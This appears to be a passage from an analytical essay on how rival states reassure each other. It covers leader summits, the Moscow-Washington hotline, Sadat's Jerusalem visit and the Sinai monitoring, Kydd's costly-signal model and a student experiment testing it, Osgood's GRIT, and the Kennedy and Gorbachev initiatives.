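Lind advises governments that fear a backlash to mourn together without accusing anyone. French and West German leaders did this at Reims cathedral in 1962 and at Verdun in 1984, where they presented past wars as catastrophes that militarism had brought on both peoples. Lind admits that this approach plays down terrible crimes and would be wrong if the goal were justice.

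### Meetings between leaders

Leaders often claim that they can judge a rival better in person. Wheeler turned this intuition into a theory in *Trusting Enemies*, which he debated with Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019) in *Roundtable XI-4*. He argues that two leaders who meet face to face can bond, so that each comes to care about the other's security and eventually stops calculating the risk of betrayal. They can then recognise a peaceful signal that they would otherwise explain away. This bond can form only if each leader first accepts that the other may be acting out of fear.

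The political scientist Janice Gross Stein thought these conditions were so demanding that the theory might rarely apply. Only one of Wheeler's three main cases, that of the American and Soviet leaders at the end of the Cold War, produced both a bond and an agreement. The prime ministers of India and Pakistan came to trust each other after meeting in Lahore, but Pakistan's generals sabotaged the result. In the third case, the American and Iranian leaders never met.

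Keren Yarhi-Milo, the other reviewer, objected that Wheeler does not explain how trust spreads from two leaders to the officials and citizens who must sustain an agreement. She also found it unclear whether leaders bond because each already has evidence that the other is trustworthy, or acquire that evidence by bonding. If leaders must judge each other accurately before they can bond, bonding cannot be what makes that judgement possible.

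Stein and Wheeler disagreed about the relationship between Donald Trump and North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un. After the two men met in Singapore in 2018, Trump spoke of a "very special bond" and said he trusted Kim. Their next summit, in Hanoi, ended without an agreement, and Kim tested a short-range missile a few months later. Stein concluded that personal trust had not been enough to overcome their disagreements. Wheeler replied that no outsider could yet know whether the two men had really stopped calculating, and that one or both might be faking the bond to win concessions.

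His reply defends the theory but makes it less useful to officials. If outsiders can't tell a real bond from a fake one, a leader's report of good personal chemistry is weak evidence about the other side. A meeting can still help a leader find out what the other leader fears or could accept.

### The hotline as an invitation to trust

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline between their leaders in August 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous year, ordinary messages had travelled so slowly that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, broadcast one of his replies on the radio. By the late 1960s regular diplomatic channels were at least as fast as the hotline, yet leaders continued to use it in crises. Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, argue that it had become a symbol, and that a leader who used it was proposing that both sides act for a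 while as if they trusted each other. Simon and Simon expect this to work only if both leaders see the situation as a crisis, keep the exchange private and lack enough personal trust to manage without it.

Their best evidence comes from the Six-Day War of June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Jordan and Syria. In May, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had taken five days to answer a letter from President Lyndon Johnson, and his reply contained a threat. Once the war began, the two men exchanged 19 hotline messages in six days, and Kosygin at first dropped the threats and accusations. When Egypt accused the United States of joining the war, Johnson denied it and suggested Kosygin check the position of the American fleet. Kosygin then told Egypt's ambassador that the accusation was false. He cited Johnson's personal word, but also Soviet intelligence, which had seen no unusual American activity.

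That trust weakened when Israel went on fighting after a ceasefire. On 10 June Kosygin warned of a clash that could lead to a "grave catastrophe", though the two leaders kept talking until the war ended. Trust also declined during the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours. Richard Nixon assured the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that the United States would make the ceasefire hold, but the fighting continued. After Washington also raised its military alert level, Brezhnev wrote of a "crisis of confidence".

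Simon and Simon chose two crises that ended peacefully, and they had few Soviet documents, so they can't show how much the hotline contributed to the peaceful outcomes. Kosygin's allies were losing badly in 1967, which would have made him more cooperative through any channel.

### Sadat in Jerusalem

On 9 November 1977 President Anwar Sadat told Egypt's parliament that he would go even to the Knesset in search of peace. Ten days later he landed in Israel, which Egypt did not recognise and had fought four years earlier. In his memoirs, which Atran and Axelrod quote, he described a "psychological barrier" of suspicion, fear, hate and misunderstanding between Israel and the Arabs. He felt able to confront it because the 1973 war had restored Egypt's pride. In the Knesset he publicly recognised Israel but also demanded a Palestinian state and Israel's withdrawal from all the land it had occupied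 in 1967.

Sadat gave Israel this recognition before securing anything in return. His foreign minister resigned over the trip, and several Arab governments froze relations with Egypt within weeks. After Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in March 1979, the Arab League suspended Egypt's membership for ten years. Islamist soldiers whose grievances included the peace with Israel assassinated Sadat in October 1981.

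These losses made the visit better evidence of peaceful intent than most gestures. If Egypt had been planning another war, it would have wanted to keep Syria, its partner in 1973, and the visit drove Syria away. The visit could still have been a deception. Egypt had disguised its preparations for the 1973 attack as a military exercise, and days before Sadat arrived, the Israeli chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, publicly warned that the visit might be another trick.

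Stein argues that the visit led most of Israel's senior leaders to read Sadat's intentions correctly. For the first time, they actively considered leaving the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured from Egypt in 1967, in exchange for recognition and a permanent peace. Wheeler answers that Begin, who had become prime minister earlier in 1977, did not take the visit as evidence of peaceful intent, and that reaching a treaty required President Jimmy Carter's mediation at Camp David. Both could be right, since Begin may have been more suspicious than his colleagues. Stein adds that Begin and Sadat disliked each other intensely, so their agreement did not depend on a bond between them.

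Other Israelis also began to press for a deal. In March 1978 a group of 348 reserve officers and soldiers published a letter urging Begin not to miss the chance of peace, and the Peace Now movement grew out of it. That September the Knesset approved the Camp David agreements, including the removal of Israeli settlements from Sinai, by 84 votes to 19. Its members were also judging the terms and American promises of support, so the vote does not measure the effect of Sadat's visit alone.

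### Monitored limits in Sinai

Egypt and Israel had begun to limit and monitor their forces before Sadat's visit. Under agreements in 1974 and 1975 they thinned out their troops in Sinai and let United Nations forces patrol a buffer zone between them. American civilians watched the approaches to two strategic mountain passes. The 1979 treaty went much further. Israel agreed to return the whole peninsula in stages over three years, and both countries accepted permanent limits on their forces near the border:

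| Zone | Forces allowed |
|---|---|
| A, western Sinai | One Egyptian mechanised division with up to 22,000 troops and 230 tanks |
| B, central Sinai | Four battalions of Egyptian border troops with light weapons, up to 4,000 in all |
| C, eastern Sinai | Egyptian civil police and international monitors |
| D, a strip inside Israel | Four Israeli infantry battalions, up to 4,000 troops and no tanks |

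The treaty between Egypt and Israel called for United Nations monitors, but the Soviet Union opposed this. In 1981 the two countries therefore agreed, with American help, to create a separate organisation, the Multinational Force and Observers. Its observers must check compliance at least twice a month, and within 48 hours if either government asks.

To attack, Egypt would first have to move its tanks east across lightly defended desert, where the observers and Israeli intelligence could see them. Israel would have time to mobilise, so it would lose less if it had misjudged Egypt. In the earlier formula, if the loss from exploitation falls from 4 to 1, the trust that a benign state needs falls from 80% to 50%.

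When Sadat died, Israel still held eastern Sinai. His visit had opened direct talks and made it politically easier for Begin's government to offer land, but Israelis could not tell from the visit what Sadat's successor, Hosni Mubarak, would do with that land. Israel completed its withdrawal on schedule in April 1982, and the observers began work the same day.

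## Choosing the size of a conciliatory first step

Israel and Egypt tried limited steps in Sinai before Israel agreed to return all of it. A government that wants to test a rival this way has to decide how much to risk at the start. The rival will suspect a trick if the government offers almost nothing, but offering too much could let a hostile rival do it lasting harm. Scholars of reassurance disagree about whether an offer between these extremes can be useful.

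### Too cheap or too dangerous

Offensive realists, the best known being John Mearsheimer, think almost no conciliatory gesture is both safe enough to make and big enough to show good intentions. Yoder and Haynes describe this argument as a "Goldilocks problem". On this view, when a state feels insecure, any gesture big enough to mean something could ruin the state, so even a benign one will refuse to make it. When a state is safe enough to make the gesture, a hostile state could make it too and hide its aims until it has a better chance to expand, so the gesture doesn't show whether the state is benign.

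Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argued that neither a state's behaviour nor its domestic character reliably reveals its intentions. He summarised the case for policymakers in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. Deep arms cuts can leave a great power vulnerable and suggest that it lacks resolve, and he finds that great powers have rarely tried them. Buying only defensive weapons is also difficult. Governments at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not agree on which weapons were defensive, and a great power with several missions needs both offensive and defensive weapons. A state planning aggression also has good reason to look peaceful.

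Rosato also dismisses membership of international institutions, arguing that bodies such as the League of Nations and the United Nations neither required members to renounce force explicitly nor allowed penalties for breaking the rules. This is overstated, since the United Nations Charter requires members to refrain from the threat or use of force, and the Security Council can impose sanctions. But the Council's five permanent members can veto any penalty against themselves, so a hostile great power gives up little by joining.

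In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), Rosato extended his pessimism to cases that other scholars treat as examples of mutual trust, including Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906.

Great powers rarely make deep concessions, but if hostile states almost never make them, the few that do occur are strong evidence of benign aims. To argue that concessions cannot reveal benign aims, a skeptic would have to show more than rarity. He would have to show that no concession of any size would be acceptable to a benign state and unattractive to a hostile one.

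### A small issue before a large one

Kydd challenged that claim with a model in which two states deal with a small issue before a large one. The large issue might be a treaty to halve both armies, and the small one a withdrawal of troops from a border region. On each issue, both states decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each state sees what the other did about the border before deciding on the treaty.

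The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by a number, α, which measures the first-step stakes. If α is 0.5, everything the two states could win or lose at the border is worth half as much as the equivalent result on the treaty. For the main issue, Yoder and Haynes use these payoffs:

| Outcome on the main issue | Benign state | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 2/3 |
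| It defects while the rival cooperates | 2/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| It cooperates while the rival defects | 0 | 0 |

These are the payoffs from the first section on a different scale, so a benign state with no further evidence will still cooperate on the main issue only if its trust in the other state, *t*, is above 1/2. Suppose *t* is below 1/2 for both states.

Kydd looked for conditions under which benign states would be willing to risk the first step and hostile states would not want to copy it. If those conditions hold, the first round reveals which type each state is, and two benign states can go on to cooperate over the treaty.

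For a hostile state, cooperating in the first round costs α/3 whatever its rival does. It gets 2/3 instead of 1 if the rival cooperates, and 0 instead of 1/3 if the rival defects, with both differences scaled by α. In return, it gains a chance to deceive the rival over the treaty. A benign rival that believed the signal would cooperate, and the hostile state would get 1 by exploiting it instead of 1/3 from mutual defection. That gain is 2/3, and the rival is benign with probability *t*, so on average the deception is worth 2*t*/3. The hostile state will not copy the step if

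**α/3 ≥ 2*t*/3, which means α ≥ 2*t*.**

A benign state that takes the step gains α/3 if its rival takes it too, because it prefers mutual cooperation to exploitation. It loses α/3 if the rival defects. The average loss is therefore α(1 − 2*t*)/3. Taking the step also opens the way to cooperation on the treaty, which is worth 1 instead of 1/3 if the rival is benign. That benefit is again worth 2*t*/3 on average, so the benign state will take the step if

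**α(1 − 2*t*)/3 ≤ 2*t*/3, which means α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).**

Both types gain equally from being believed, but the benign state gives up less by taking the first step, because it might meet a cooperative rival and would rather cooperate with such a rival than cheat it. Since 1 − 2*t* is less than 1 whenever *t* is above zero, the upper limit on the size of the step is higher than the lower limit, so there is always a step of the right size.

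How much room there is depends heavily on trust:

| Trust before the first step (*t*) | Smallest α that a hostile state will not copy | Largest α that a benign state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.0204 |

### Finding the range in practice

The right first step gets smaller as trust falls. A hostile state copies the step hoping to deceive a benign rival, so if it thinks few of its rivals are benign, a small sacrifice will deter it. But most governments would still not consider the step small when trust is 1/3, because it has to be worth at least two thirds of the main issue.

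When trust is above 1/2, a government learns almost nothing from a rival's response to a modest first step. A benign state would be willing to cooperate on the treaty even without new evidence, so a hostile rival can behave well at the border and then cheat on the treaty. The first step would deter this only if it were worth more than the treaty. A fairly trusting government should therefore put little weight on a rival's good conduct over something minor.

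At the other end of the table, the range becomes too narrow for a government to find reliably. If each side gives the other a 10% chance of being benign, the step must be worth between 20% and 25% of the main issue. No foreign ministry can compare a border region with an arms treaty that precisely. A small difference in trust can also leave no step that a benign state would take and a hostile state would not copy. A benign state with trust of 8% would refuse any step worth more than 19%, but a hostile state with trust of 10% would copy anything below 20%.

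If the two sides trust each other to different degrees, they may need steps of different sizes. Suppose one state has trust of 1/3 and the other 1/10. A step worth a quarter of the main issue to each of them is the most the more suspicious state will risk, but it is too small to deter the more trusting state if that state is hostile. The more trusting state should therefore give up more at first. This could be hard to defend at home, where critics will ask why the concessions are unequal.

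In another possible outcome of the game, both states defect in both rounds because each expects the other to. Yoder and Haynes follow Kydd in setting this outcome aside, since two benign states with enough trust have no reason to settle for it. This reasoning is less convincing when each state thinks the other is probably hostile. Kydd's result shows that two benign states can reassure each other if they expect the first step to work, but they still need some way to form that expectation.

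### When a benign state has more to lose

Kydd's guarantee depends on the assumption that benign and hostile states lose the same amount if a rival exploits them. In his model, only hostile states also give up a gain by cooperating, so a benign state is always more willing to take the step.

Real concessions can do other harm. Suppose a troop withdrawal encourages a third country to make trouble, which lowers the payoff to either type by α/3, whatever the rival does. When trust is 1/3, the workable range shrinks from 2/3–2 to 1/3–1/2. A smaller step is then enough to deter a hostile state, but the narrower range leaves less room for error.

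If only the benign state suffered that extra loss, it would refuse any step worth more than 1/2, while a hostile state would copy any step worth less than 2/3, so no size would work. The offensive realists would then be right. This could happen if the benign state had dangerous neighbours and the hostile state had already subdued its own.

Yoder identifies similar difficulties in most of the reassuring acts that scholars recommend. An arms treaty reassures the other side only if it favours that side, because a hostile state would also sign one that favoured itself. But such a treaty leaves a benign state more exposed. A benign state gives up nothing by choosing defensive weapons when they are also the most efficient ones, but then many hostile states would buy them too.

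Supporting the international order that a rival prefers can also take a lot of resources, so a benign state may leave the work to a richer one. Yoder's example is the United States in the late nineteenth century, which kept its tariffs high while Britain kept its markets open. British observers found it hard to tell whether the Americans disliked free trade or were merely leaving Britain to support it.

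Some first steps are not subject to the upper limit because the rival can do little to exploit them. In December 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev allowed the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov to return to Moscow from internal exile. This was a large step in Soviet politics, but Washington could not have used it to attack the Soviet Union. Even a government that fears its rival can take large steps of this kind. But tolerating a dissident is evidence about a government's foreign policy only if governments that want to expand abroad are also less willing to tolerate dissent at home.

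### Testing the model on students

Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, to play Kydd's game for money at Purdue University. They collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. In every game, a computer paired two players at random and assigned each a benign or hostile type. Players knew their own type, but knew only the probability that their partner was benign, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The second-round payoffs were those in the table above, in dollars. The first-round payoffs were the same amounts multiplied by α, which was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2.

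After the first round, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type, and stated how confident they were. A correct guess earned them 50 cents. They then played the second round. The researchers could therefore compare how informative a signal was with how informative players thought it was.

Cooperative signals were more informative when the stakes were higher. Benign players sent less than 60% of them when α was 0.2, and nearly 85% when it was 2. If about half of all players were benign, as the average of the three probabilities suggests, benign players were a little under 1.5 times as likely as others to send a cooperative signal in the first case, and a little under 5.7 times as likely in the second. Players seemed to understand this, since a cooperative move raised their trust more when the stakes were higher.

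Benign players became less willing to cooperate as the stakes grew, while hostile players' cooperation dropped sharply as soon as α rose from 0.2 to 0.4, so benign pairs did best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd had predicted.

The theory predicts that benign pairs will always cooperate in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, but they still cooperated much less often than that. With all levels of trust combined, their cooperation rate peaked at just over 40%, when α was 0.6. With high initial trust, it reached 54% when α was 1. With trust of 1/3, they failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even at intermediate stakes. Kydd had argued that benign states could reassure each other however mistrustful they were at first. The low rates at low trust count against a strong reading of that claim, though they are less surprising given how the workable range shrinks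 as trust falls.

Part of the problem was that many benign players never took the first step. Yoder and Haynes identified the conditions in which a benign player would have done better to take it, given how other players actually behaved. Benign players still defected 43.4% of the time in those conditions. For example, with high trust and an α of 0.6, a benign player who cooperated in the first round could expect to earn $0.91 in total, compared with $0.65 for one who defected.

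Some of these players may have disliked risk, but they also interpreted signals differently. When a partner cooperated, their trust rose by about 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for benign players who had cooperated themselves. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who had cooperated. Yoder and Haynes take this as a sign that some people assume the worst, much as offensive realists say states must. Carelessness could also explain some of the wrong guesses, although the researchers found no sign that players behaved differently as the sessions went on.

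The workable range changes when some benign rivals are too timid to take the first step. Suppose a third of rivals are benign, but only 60% of those dare to take it. The chance of meeting a cooperative rival is then 20%, so the workable range is the one for *t* = 0.2, which is 0.40 to 0.67, and not the one for *t* = 1/3. In preliminary trials with low trust, Yoder and Haynes found that reassurance worked best at lower stakes than the theory predicted. A government that thinks its rival may be benign but frightened should probably start with a smaller step than it otherwise would.

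### From students to governments

The experiment's subjects were undergraduates playing for a dollar, who had far less at stake than ministers who could lose a war. Yoder and Haynes cite a study by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz which found that students and military officers made different choices and handled uncertainty differently. They argue, however, that the bias from using students probably strengthens their main finding. If students reason less carefully than policymakers but still respond to the stakes as the theory predicts, policymakers should too.

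The same argument weakens the more pessimistic finding. If policymakers are more rational than students, they might cooperate more often than the players did. Yoder and Haynes accept this but doubt the gap is large, because many of their participants were studying economics at a highly ranked university and should have understood the incentives.

I trust the direction of the results more than the percentages, because the laboratory removed much of what makes reassurance hard. Players knew exactly how likely their partner was to be benign and how much each step was worth, and they saw every move clearly, whereas governments must guess all three. Governments' relative power may also change between the first step and the main issue. Officials who most need reassurance may respond to it least, as Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun found in *The Price of Peace* (2020).

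On the other hand, the players could not talk, had no advisers and were paired at random. Two governments can discuss beforehand what a first step would mean and spend months watching how the other reacts. These advantages might make up for some of the difficulties, but the experiment cannot show how much.

### Paying now, paying later and getting it back

A first step in Kydd's game is risky but can benefit the sender immediately, since two states that both cooperate at the border are both better off. Other gestures have a definite cost. Quek sorts these costs into four kinds by when the sender incurs them and whether the total depends on keeping its word. Tied-hands costs come later, and only if the sender breaks its promise. The other three kinds are sunk, installment and reducible costs. Quek mostly discusses threats, but each kind has an equivalent in reassurance.

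A government could sink a cost by bulldozing a new airfield near its rival's border, losing the money it spent on construction. The expense alone should not reassure anyone, because under the payoffs above, benign and hostile states gain equally from being believed and would waste equal amounts of money to be believed. Bulldozing the airfield is evidence of benign aims only if the airfield was more useful to a state planning an attack than to a benign one, so demolishing an equally expensive opera house would prove nothing about the government's intentions.

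Installment costs are fixed costs that the sender will pay in the future. For example, a government could commit to spending $50 million a year for 20 years on a neutral force to patrol the border. Quek distinguishes between commitments that the sender cannot escape and those it might stop honouring, which may need a further penalty to make them believable.

An escapable commitment is also weaker as reassurance because it costs a deceiver less than a sincere government. A government that means to keep the peace expects to pay the full $1 billion, while one that means to attack after two years expects to pay only $100 million. The rival could ask for the whole sum in advance, which would make it a sunk cost, or wait several years before relying on the promise.

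Reducible costs are costs that the sender pays up front but can offset later by keeping its promise. A government might deposit $2 billion with a neutral bank and get it back after ten years if its troops have stayed out of the border region. It might also convert a tank factory to make tractors, paying for the new machinery immediately and recovering the money from sales as long as it doesn't go back to making tanks.

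A large enough deposit, like a public pledge with a heavy penalty, protects the rival without revealing much about the sender's aims. But the sender has already handed over the deposit, while the rival has to guess whether voters or allies will really impose the penalty for breaking a pledge.

Quek's historical examples show how reducible costs can also make a threat more convincing. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo Bay. The evacuation was an immediate burden, but it reduced what the United States would lose in a war. A government that wants to reassure a rival should avoid such preparations, even purely protective ones such as bomb shelters, and spend on measures that make peace more profitable.

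Quek's 2017 survey experiment on threats also covered these three kinds of cost. The average credibility ratings, again from 0 to 6, were:

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

When costs were low, only reducible costs made a threat more credible. A small sunk cost made it no more credible than no cost at all, perhaps because respondents thought a determined country would have accepted a larger one. Installment costs had no statistically significant effect compared with a cost of zero, even when they were high, which suggests that people discount costs a country has yet to incur.

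Reducible costs may look better here than they are, because their low starting point makes the later rise look larger. When the threat cost nothing, respondents still gave the reducible version an average of only 3.11, compared with 4.00 for the installment version. At the highest cost, the reducible version scored 4.95, nearly the same as the 4.91 for tied hands.

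## Carrying out a series of unilateral steps

Kydd's model allows one small step before the main issue. A government can also spread its reassurance over many steps and base the size of each new one on the rival's replies. The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out a procedure for this in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT, and described it as an arms race in reverse.

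### Osgood's rules

Governments need no agreement to run an arms race, because each builds weapons in response to what the other has built. Osgood thought that one government acting alone could start the same process in the opposite direction. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes several of his rules. His main ones were:

| Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Keep enough nuclear and conventional forces to answer an attack | A rival that exploits a step can do only limited harm |
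| Announce each step publicly beforehand, as part of a policy of reducing tension | The rival knows what to look for and why |
| Invite a reply in some form, but do not demand one | The rival can choose an answer that does not look like surrender |
| Take the step on schedule, even if the rival has promised nothing | The rival learns that announcements are reliable |
| Vary the steps between arms, trade, science, law and different regions | The sender does not keep weakening itself in one place |
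| Keep the field, place and timing secret until the announcement | The rival cannot prepare to take advantage |
| Continue for a considerable time, despite silence or crises elsewhere | A suspicious rival may need several steps to change its mind |
| Take a larger risk next time if the rival answers | The sender's exposure grows only as evidence comes in |

For example, a government might announce in March that it will move an artillery regiment back from the border in April, and invite its rival to take a comparable step of its choosing. It would move the regiment in April even if the rival had not responded. If the rival then reopened a railway across the border, the government might withdraw a whole division. If the rival did nothing, the government would try another small step, such as releasing some detained fishermen.

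The rule about taking larger risks is consistent with Kydd's model, in which the step needed to deter a hostile state grows as trust rises. If two governments kept exchanging the same small gesture, they would learn less from it as their trust grew.

According to the nonproliferation specialist Sarah Bidgood, Wheeler objects that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival will stay trustworthy as the stakes rise. A hostile state could reciprocate every small step and then exploit the first one large enough to be worth it. Osgood seems to have taken this danger more seriously later. Bidgood reports that his 1980 version of the criteria put much more emphasis on protecting the sender if the other side defects.

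The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz raised political objections to such steps in *Unilateral Initiatives* in the 1960s. He argued that officials under stress may not respond rationally to a conciliatory step, especially if they gain little by doing so. Workers in arms factories might also fear such steps more than the Cold War, on which their jobs depended.

### What an announcement adds

A rival can see a troop withdrawal whether or not it is announced. The psychologist Svenn Lindskold used a series of laboratory games to test whether announcing a conciliatory step still makes a difference. In *Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (Lindskold and Finch, 1981), 48 people played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Their simulated opponent cooperated in half of the first ten rounds and in all of the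 last ten.

After the tenth round, some players received a handwritten note saying, in effect, that their opponent would cooperate because this was how both could earn the most points. Others received a note saying the opponent would cooperate if they did, and the rest received no note. Players who received the unconditional note cooperated most, particularly in the last ten rounds, and those who received the conditional note cooperated more than those who received none.

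The announcement therefore had an effect beyond that of the conduct alone. This is compatible with the theory of cheap talk, because players could check the note against the opponent's later moves, which matched it. Without a note, a player whose opponent has cooperated half the time cannot easily distinguish a policy from a series of coin tosses. The experiment does not show how players would have treated a second note from an opponent that had broken its first promise.

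*Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (Betz, 1991) compared GRIT with tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. The 80 participants had six choices in each round instead of two, and the instructions described the game as an arms race. Participants cooperated more when the simulated opponent used GRIT than when it used tit-for-tat, and they cooperated most when the GRIT opponent also explained itself. Explicit communication also made them less likely to deceive the GRIT opponent. But they exploited the GRIT opponent more often than the tit-for-tat opponent, and Betz suggested that GRIT might need changes to prevent this.

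Advisers disagree about how specific the invitation should be. Horowitz considered a unilateral initiative genuine only if it came without a demand for a matching step. Walter Kemp, in *Costly Signals*, recommends that Russia and Ukraine tell each other clearly what kind of reply they expect, and warns that a rival may read an unexplained step as weakness. Lindskold's results favour promising the step unconditionally, but a government can do that and still describe the reply it would like. In a war, a government has stronger reasons to stop if no reply comes, because unanswered restraint can lead to deaths.

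### Kennedy's speech and the test ban

On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy argued in a graduation speech at American University in Washington that peace with the Soviet Union was possible. He had to persuade the Soviet government, Americans used to anticommunism, and allies who feared that he would abandon them. He announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would meet in Moscow to discuss a ban on nuclear tests. He also said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not.

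Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the authorities largely stopped jamming Western radio broadcasts. On 15 June Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a treaty that still allowed underground tests, which ended a long dispute over inspections. Negotiators finished the treaty on 25 July, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August. In October Kennedy approved sales of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

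The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy experiment". He argued that Washington stopped taking the small steps because they worked too well. In passages quoted by Clinton St. Quarterly, he wrote that by autumn the public's hopes were too high, West Germany was objecting and an election was approaching. The Soviet government had also begun to offer its own initiatives. Washington had to respond to them or lose the goodwill it had gained, and it risked losing control of the pace.

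This reading is open to several objections. Kennedy could announce the Moscow talks only because Khrushchev had already agreed to them, and the Soviet government had accepted the idea of a hotline in April. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him another reason to improve relations with the West. The speech may have sped up an agreement both sides already wanted.

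The early moves also required little sacrifice. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in November 1962, and the Soviet Union was relying more on missiles than on bombers. A hostile government could have made the same moves, so they were weak evidence of benign aims. The treaty did limit testing, but both countries moved their tests underground and continued them for decades.

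Kennedy was not following Osgood's plan either, as far as anyone knows. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, told Clinton St. Quarterly that he had not heard of GRIT until recently and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Bidgood found Osgood's book listed in Kennedy's papers, but a man in Ann Arbor had sent it, and the listing doesn't show that Kennedy read it. The episode is therefore a better illustration of how quickly small steps can follow one another than a test of Osgood's rules.

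### Gorbachev's steps and the American response

Gorbachev's first unilateral steps failed to persuade Washington. In April 1985, a month after taking office, he froze the deployment of intermediate-range missiles in Europe. American officials objected that the freeze would preserve a large Soviet lead. In July he announced a halt to nuclear tests, to begin on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to join and extended the halt several times while the Americans continued testing. The Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987.

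The moratorium met most of Osgood's conditions. Gorbachev announced it, began it on time, asked for a reply and continued it for a year and a half without one. But the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests, so it gave up little in the first months, and American officials doubted that they could detect every violation of a ban. They also wanted to keep testing for as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons.

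That last reason limits what GRIT can achieve. A government that prefers its own weapons to mutual restraint will not reciprocate, even if it believes its rival is sincere. Matthew Evangelista's *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* examines talks in which Washington and Moscow had come close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty by May 1955. Declassified American documents suggest that the United States did not want an agreement at the time.

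American opinion changed much more between late 1986 and the summer of 1988. George Shultz, the secretary of state, later wrote that Sakharov's release from exile impressed some of Gorbachev's most severe sceptics. The number of Jews allowed to emigrate rose from about 1,000 in 1986 to many times that two years later. The Soviet government also relaxed censorship under *glasnost*, or openness, and legalised some private business under *perestroika*, or restructuring.

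Memoirs can make early signs look clearer than they were, but some records from the time show the same change. In 1987 Shultz reported from Moscow that the Soviet Union was changing. After her own visit that year, Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, wrote to Reagan that the West should encourage Gorbachev's effort to create a more open society. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, wrote in 1988 that Gorbachev and his reforms had "undeniably improved the overall climate" between the superpowers.

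In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. It required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States and to admit inspectors. Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan in May 1988. Later that month Reagan said in Red Square that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to "another time, another era".

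Gorbachev announced his largest unilateral cuts only after that, on 7 December 1988, when he told the United Nations that the Soviet armed forces would shrink by 500,000 troops within two years. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and the Soviet Union would remove a total of 10,000 tanks from Eastern Europe and its own European territory. Douglas MacEachin, who led the CIA's analysis of the Soviet Union, told senators the same day that anyone who had predicted such a cut a week earlier would have been called crazy.

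Some members of George H. W. Bush's new administration suspected that the troop cuts were part of a peace offensive meant to divide NATO. In a National Intelligence Estimate of April 1989, some analysts called the new Soviet policies largely tactical, a way to gain breathing space, while others saw a fundamental rethinking of Soviet interests. In a directive signed that September, Bush called for changes in Soviet forces that Moscow could reverse only by doing itself great economic and political harm. Meanwhile, American intelligence could watch Soviet tank divisions leave Eastern Europe, and their withdrawal made a surprise attack less likely whatever Gorbachev wanted.

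These records suggest that the test moratorium changed few officials' minds. Domestic reform and the missile treaty did more to change the views of Reagan and Shultz. The troop cuts came too late to explain why Reagan had softened, but they mattered more to officials who had to judge what the Soviet army could do.

### Signals, weakness and reform

Kydd explains the Soviet case through costly signals. A state planning to invade Western Europe would have needed the tanks that Gorbachev withdrew and would have been reluctant to give up so many more missiles than its rival. In his 2005 book, Kydd called the 1987 missile treaty the first important signal of this kind.

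Others attribute Gorbachev's moves mainly to economic weakness. The Soviet Union had a stagnating economy and was spending heavily on its army and allies. Even a hostile Soviet leader might have cut this spending and hoped to return to competition later. In the first section's example, an act that 80% of benign states and 20% of hostile ones would carry out raised trust from 1/3 to 2/3. If economic trouble raised those shares to 90% and 60%, the same act would raise trust only to about 43%.

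Weakness cannot fully explain the concessions, since Gorbachev's predecessors also faced a slowing economy and did not make them. But weakness gives the rival a separate reason to relax, because a weaker state can do less damage if the rival has misjudged it. The April 1989 estimate traced the new policies to economic and social decay, but its analysts still disagreed about how long the policies would last.

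Neither explanation easily accounts for the attention Western officials paid to domestic reform. Like Sakharov's release, wider reforms give a rival little to exploit, because most of their benefits and drawbacks do not depend on what the rival does. For example, a government that reduces censorship to expose corruption benefits regardless of what foreigners do.

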